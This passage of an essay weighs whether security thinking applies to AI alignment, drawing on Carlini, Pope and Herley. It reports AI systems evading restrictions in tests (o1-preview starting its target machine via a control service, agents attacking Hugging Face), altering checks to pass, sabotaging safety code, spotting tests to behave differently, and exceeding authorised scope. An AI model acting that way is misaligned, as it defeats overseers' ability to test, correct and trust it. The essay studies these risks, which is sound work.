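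The lesson about incentives comes from internet routing. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach and by how short a route. The protocol is old and doesn't check these announcements, so a network can claim a short route to addresses it doesn't own, attract other people's traffic and drop it. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model was supposed to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret text, but the computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled the practice computer and used that service to start it.

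The comparison is imperfect because a network's owner has interests of its own, while the model may simply have learned to do whatever produces the text. In both cases, though, someone needs to check the result in a way that the owner or model can't fake. Developers can do this without settling whether a model has hostile aims.

Some malware looks for signs that it is on a researcher's computer, such as an unusually small disk, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. An AI model could look for similar signs of a test, such as a missing internet connection. But malware makes this check because its author put it there, whereas a model would have to acquire in training both the ability to recognise a test and a reason to behave differently in it. The comparison shows that good behaviour in tests can't rule out a model that does this, but not how likely such a model is.

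For the last lesson, Williams-King and colleagues compare ordinary software with NASA's. Professional code typically has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a program of 400,000 lines would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spends about $30 million a year to get a program of that size down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. For AI, they suggest having a model supply a proof that a proposed action is harmless and having simple software check the proof, which, if valid, remains valid however intelligent the model is.

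Somebody first has to define harm precisely enough to prove anything about it, and the researchers acknowledge that human intentions are difficult to formalise. A proof may also leave out something that matters. In a story on Arbital, a programmer proves that a program answers every password attempt with only "Yep" or "Nope", and concludes that it can't leak the password. The proof is correct but doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares the letters one by one and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. An attacker who can time the answers needs at most 520 different guesses (20 × 26), though each may need many repetitions.

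### Carlini's argument from the worst case

Nicholas Carlini gives a reason to test models against attackers even if the real worry is accidents. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he argues that a determined adversary provides a good estimate of the true worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model won't start deceiving them by chance, because the adversary would have found any failure that chance could produce.

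This holds only if the adversary searches well enough. Suppose a model fails in one situation in a million. Testers who make 10,000 random attempts have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If the released model then handles 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. A test that finds no failures is good evidence about even one day of use only if each attempt is as likely to expose a failure as roughly 10,000 ordinary requests combined. Gradient attacks on image classifiers can be that efficient, but Carlini doubts that anyone knows how to test a language model as thoroughly.

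The adversary also has to search the situations in which the model will work. Someone who spends 20 hours sending messages to one agent learns little about what hundreds of agents will do together over several days.

Even testing with a strong adversary may not help if the model itself is looking for gaps, because its failures then don't occur by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Testers would have to convince it of that, and it may be better at spotting tests than they are at disguising them. Carlini's argument is therefore most reassuring about models without hostile aims.

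A system that is vulnerable to attack may still be reliable when no one is attacking it. Coral's program, for example, has such rare bad inputs that it would never fail by chance, but an attacker might still break it. A successful jailbreak therefore doesn't show that a model has bad aims or will misbehave with honest users. Carlini advised alignment researchers to define their problem so that solving it doesn't also require solving adversarial attacks, because his own field had made so little progress on those.

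### Pope's objections

Pope's main objection is that training has no adversary. Users attack a finished model, but nobody inside the training process is trying to defeat it. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. A training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep succeeding at that rate, because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it.

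He is right that the algorithm has no plan, but it does search, and a search can find loopholes without a plan. Suppose a model can pass the automatic checks on its code by repairing the program, which works 30% of the time, or by altering the checks, which works 90% of the time. If reward depends only on passing, altering the checks yields three times as much reward on average, and training will favour it once the model has tried it a few times.

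Pope would reply that reward doesn't make a model care about reward. Reward strengthens whatever behavior earned it, and the effect depends heavily on what the model tries and what it learned earlier. A loophole may therefore do no harm if the model never stumbles on it, whereas an attacker would go looking for it. Developers have good reason to search their reward rules for loopholes, but not to assume that the model will find every one during training.

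If each training run independently has a 99% chance of producing a model with good values, the chance that at least one of 70 runs goes wrong is slightly over half (1 − 0.99^70). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one bad model can do. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another. If the failures are independent, three runs all fail only once in a million times. But if half of the failures come from a mistake in training data that the runs share, all three fail together about once in 200 times, which is the same problem as with the seven hidden keys.

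Developers also change the models they train, so a method that worked 99% of the time on one generation may do worse on the next. Pope expects new techniques to work with existing alignment methods, as they mostly have so far, and regards the exceptions as ordinary engineering problems.

Pope also argues that anyone will behave badly under enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values. He cares more about whether a person or an AI tries to avoid the situations that would make it act badly. He thinks it is much easier to create an AI that wants to avoid manipulation than one that nobody can manipulate. In his view, ChatGPT's answers already showed weak signs of such a preference.

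What a model writes about jailbreaks is weak evidence of what it will do, but it does seem that a model can have good aims and still be open to attack. An important difference from people is that a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on thousands of others, whereas one that fools a clerk may fail on the next.

Pope also jokes about a parenting book that would teach the security mindset as a way to guarantee a child's values. That would be a terrible way to raise a child, but banks do take precautions against adult employees, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. They do this because they can't check everyone's values and one mistake about a person could be expensive, not because they assume their staff are thieves. So the comparison with people supports leaving security thinking out of raising children, but not out of the workplace.

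Finally, Pope argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to apply, much as everyday ideas about waves and balls mislead people about quantum mechanics. He mentions that Yudkowsky assumed generative adversarial networks, a way of training programs to produce images, hadn't worked on the first try. According to their inventor, they did work on the first try, within a day.

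One wrong guess is weak evidence against a whole outlook. Pope also borrows from another field when he compares training to raising children. Some lessons from security have already proved useful in machine learning, such as the warning that testing against a fixed list of attacks makes defences look better than they are. However, those lessons concern hostile users, and Pope agrees that models face such users after release.

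### Whether the trained system becomes the adversary

Critics replied that Pope had overlooked a possible adversary, the AI itself. One said the difference between ordinary software engineering and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". An AI does think, so an alignment method that works on a model unaware of the method may fail on a model that is aware of it.

Pope answered that the mathematical laws of training are not an intelligent adversary. If developers created an AI with bad aims, they would face such an adversary and would need the security mindset. But the possibility of a hostile AI in the future doesn't mean that researchers are working against one today. He doubts that any method could withstand every level of hostile intelligence, so he thinks researchers should aim not to create one.

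Pope acknowledges that this is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Both would rather not have to outwit an AI, and both think security methods are appropriate if one turns hostile. The critic also agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but he thought most choices of reward and training data would lead to an AI with bad aims, so people need the security mindset to choose them. Pope thinks large models have already learned from their training text to interpret what their makers mean fairly well.

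The disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary training, without a hostile user, produces systems that work against their overseers. If it rarely does, developers can mostly improve their methods by trial and error and reserve security thinking for outside attacks. If it often does, they have to treat a new model as a possible attacker once it is capable enough to do harm.

Since nobody knows whether security thinking carries over to alignment, the time that precautions take matters too. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. One reader objected that banks tolerate a good deal of fraud without the financial system collapsing. That reasoning, which is also the car dealership's, offers little reassurance about an AI that nobody can switch off.

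### Demonstrations and claims that nobody can refute

Security researchers often expect anyone who claims to have found a flaw to provide a proof of concept (POC), a working demonstration. The essay *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends this habit to alignment researchers. It argues that audiences are biased towards people who predict change, because they remember changes easily but rarely remember the many times things stayed the same, so someone who makes enough vague warnings will eventually seem to have been right.

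Whether it is reasonable to demand that a critic show a specific flaw depends on the claim. If a researcher says that a program has a particular flaw, its makers can fairly ask to see it. If the makers say they are 99.99999% sure that the program has no serious flaws, an outsider can doubt them without naming one, because so many similar claims about software have turned out to be false. Sceptics reply that AI has no comparable record of disasters. Others answer that waiting for such a record would be a bad plan if people might not recover from the first disaster.

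Security specialists sometimes act before anyone has demonstrated an attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats certain crashes as security flaws before anyone has shown how to exploit them, because many similar crashes have proved exploitable. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, even though the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. But they had a mathematical argument about what a larger machine could do, whereas alignment researchers agree less about which of their arguments are sound.

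Pope adds that it is often unclear what would count as a demonstration. In security, an attacker either reads the password file or doesn't, but in alignment people can disagree about what the same result means. For example, one researcher built a small simulation in which training produced a self-reinforcing pattern that exploited a flaw in the search. About two and a half years later, another researcher repeated it with 1,000 dimensions instead of 16 and got very different results. This weakly suggested that the problem shrinks in larger systems. But real models are vastly larger than either version, and the argument continued.

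People who insist on precautions face a different difficulty. Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the fact that observation can show a system to be insecure but never that it is secure. One break-in refutes the claim that a set of measures is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a particular measure is *necessary*, meaning that any system without it is insecure. Even if a system without the measure has survived for ten years, someone may still break in tomorrow.

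New information about a real or imagined attack can therefore only add to the list of measures. According to Herley, this means that mistaken recommendations accumulate and that there is no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

Ten years of good behaviour wouldn't refute the claim that an AI without a proof of safety will turn on its makers, because the AI might be waiting. That doesn't make the claim false, but its supporters need to add a testable prediction, such as that models trained in a certain way will try to disable a monitor in at least 1% of tasks of a given kind. If the tasks are independent and testers see no attempt in 1,000 of them, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of that result would be at most about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). The test fails only if the models can tell that it is a test, so testers have to check for that separately.

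*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, the way Karl Popper thought scientific theories develop and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Developers could treat alignment claims the same way by stating exactly what a model will not do, paying people to find exceptions, and revising the claim after each one. But this works only if everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as an exception.

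### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence partly supports each side. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. This happened without a hostile user, although the researchers had deliberately told the model about ways to cheat. Pope's side can point to the remedy, which was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

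OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported in the same year that extra training had greatly reduced how often models secretly broke rules in tests. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, much as malware can behave harmlessly when it detects that it is being tested.

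The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded their restrictions without being asked to. But METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, which looks more like reward hacking than a wish to harm their overseers. The attack would have looked much the same to Hugging Face with either motive, so a company running such agents needs the same network limits regardless.

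Developers have started to rate this kind of risk. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it depends partly on what the model can do, so the rating could rise with the next model even if the training is equally good. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a model would pass Yudkowsky's Omni Test, which ignores limits on ability.

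In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had stayed within its task in OpenAI's decoy tests. The tests may have differed, but developers can't assume that a good result for one model will hold for its successor.

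A model that exceeds its scope isn't necessarily working against its overseers, since it may only be too eager to finish a task. Pope could also point out that OpenAI noticed the problem and held the model back, which is how trial and error should work. But trial and error worked here because the model showed the behaviour during testing. If a model behaved well in every test and exceeded its scope only after release, the tests would have given OpenAI no reason to delay.
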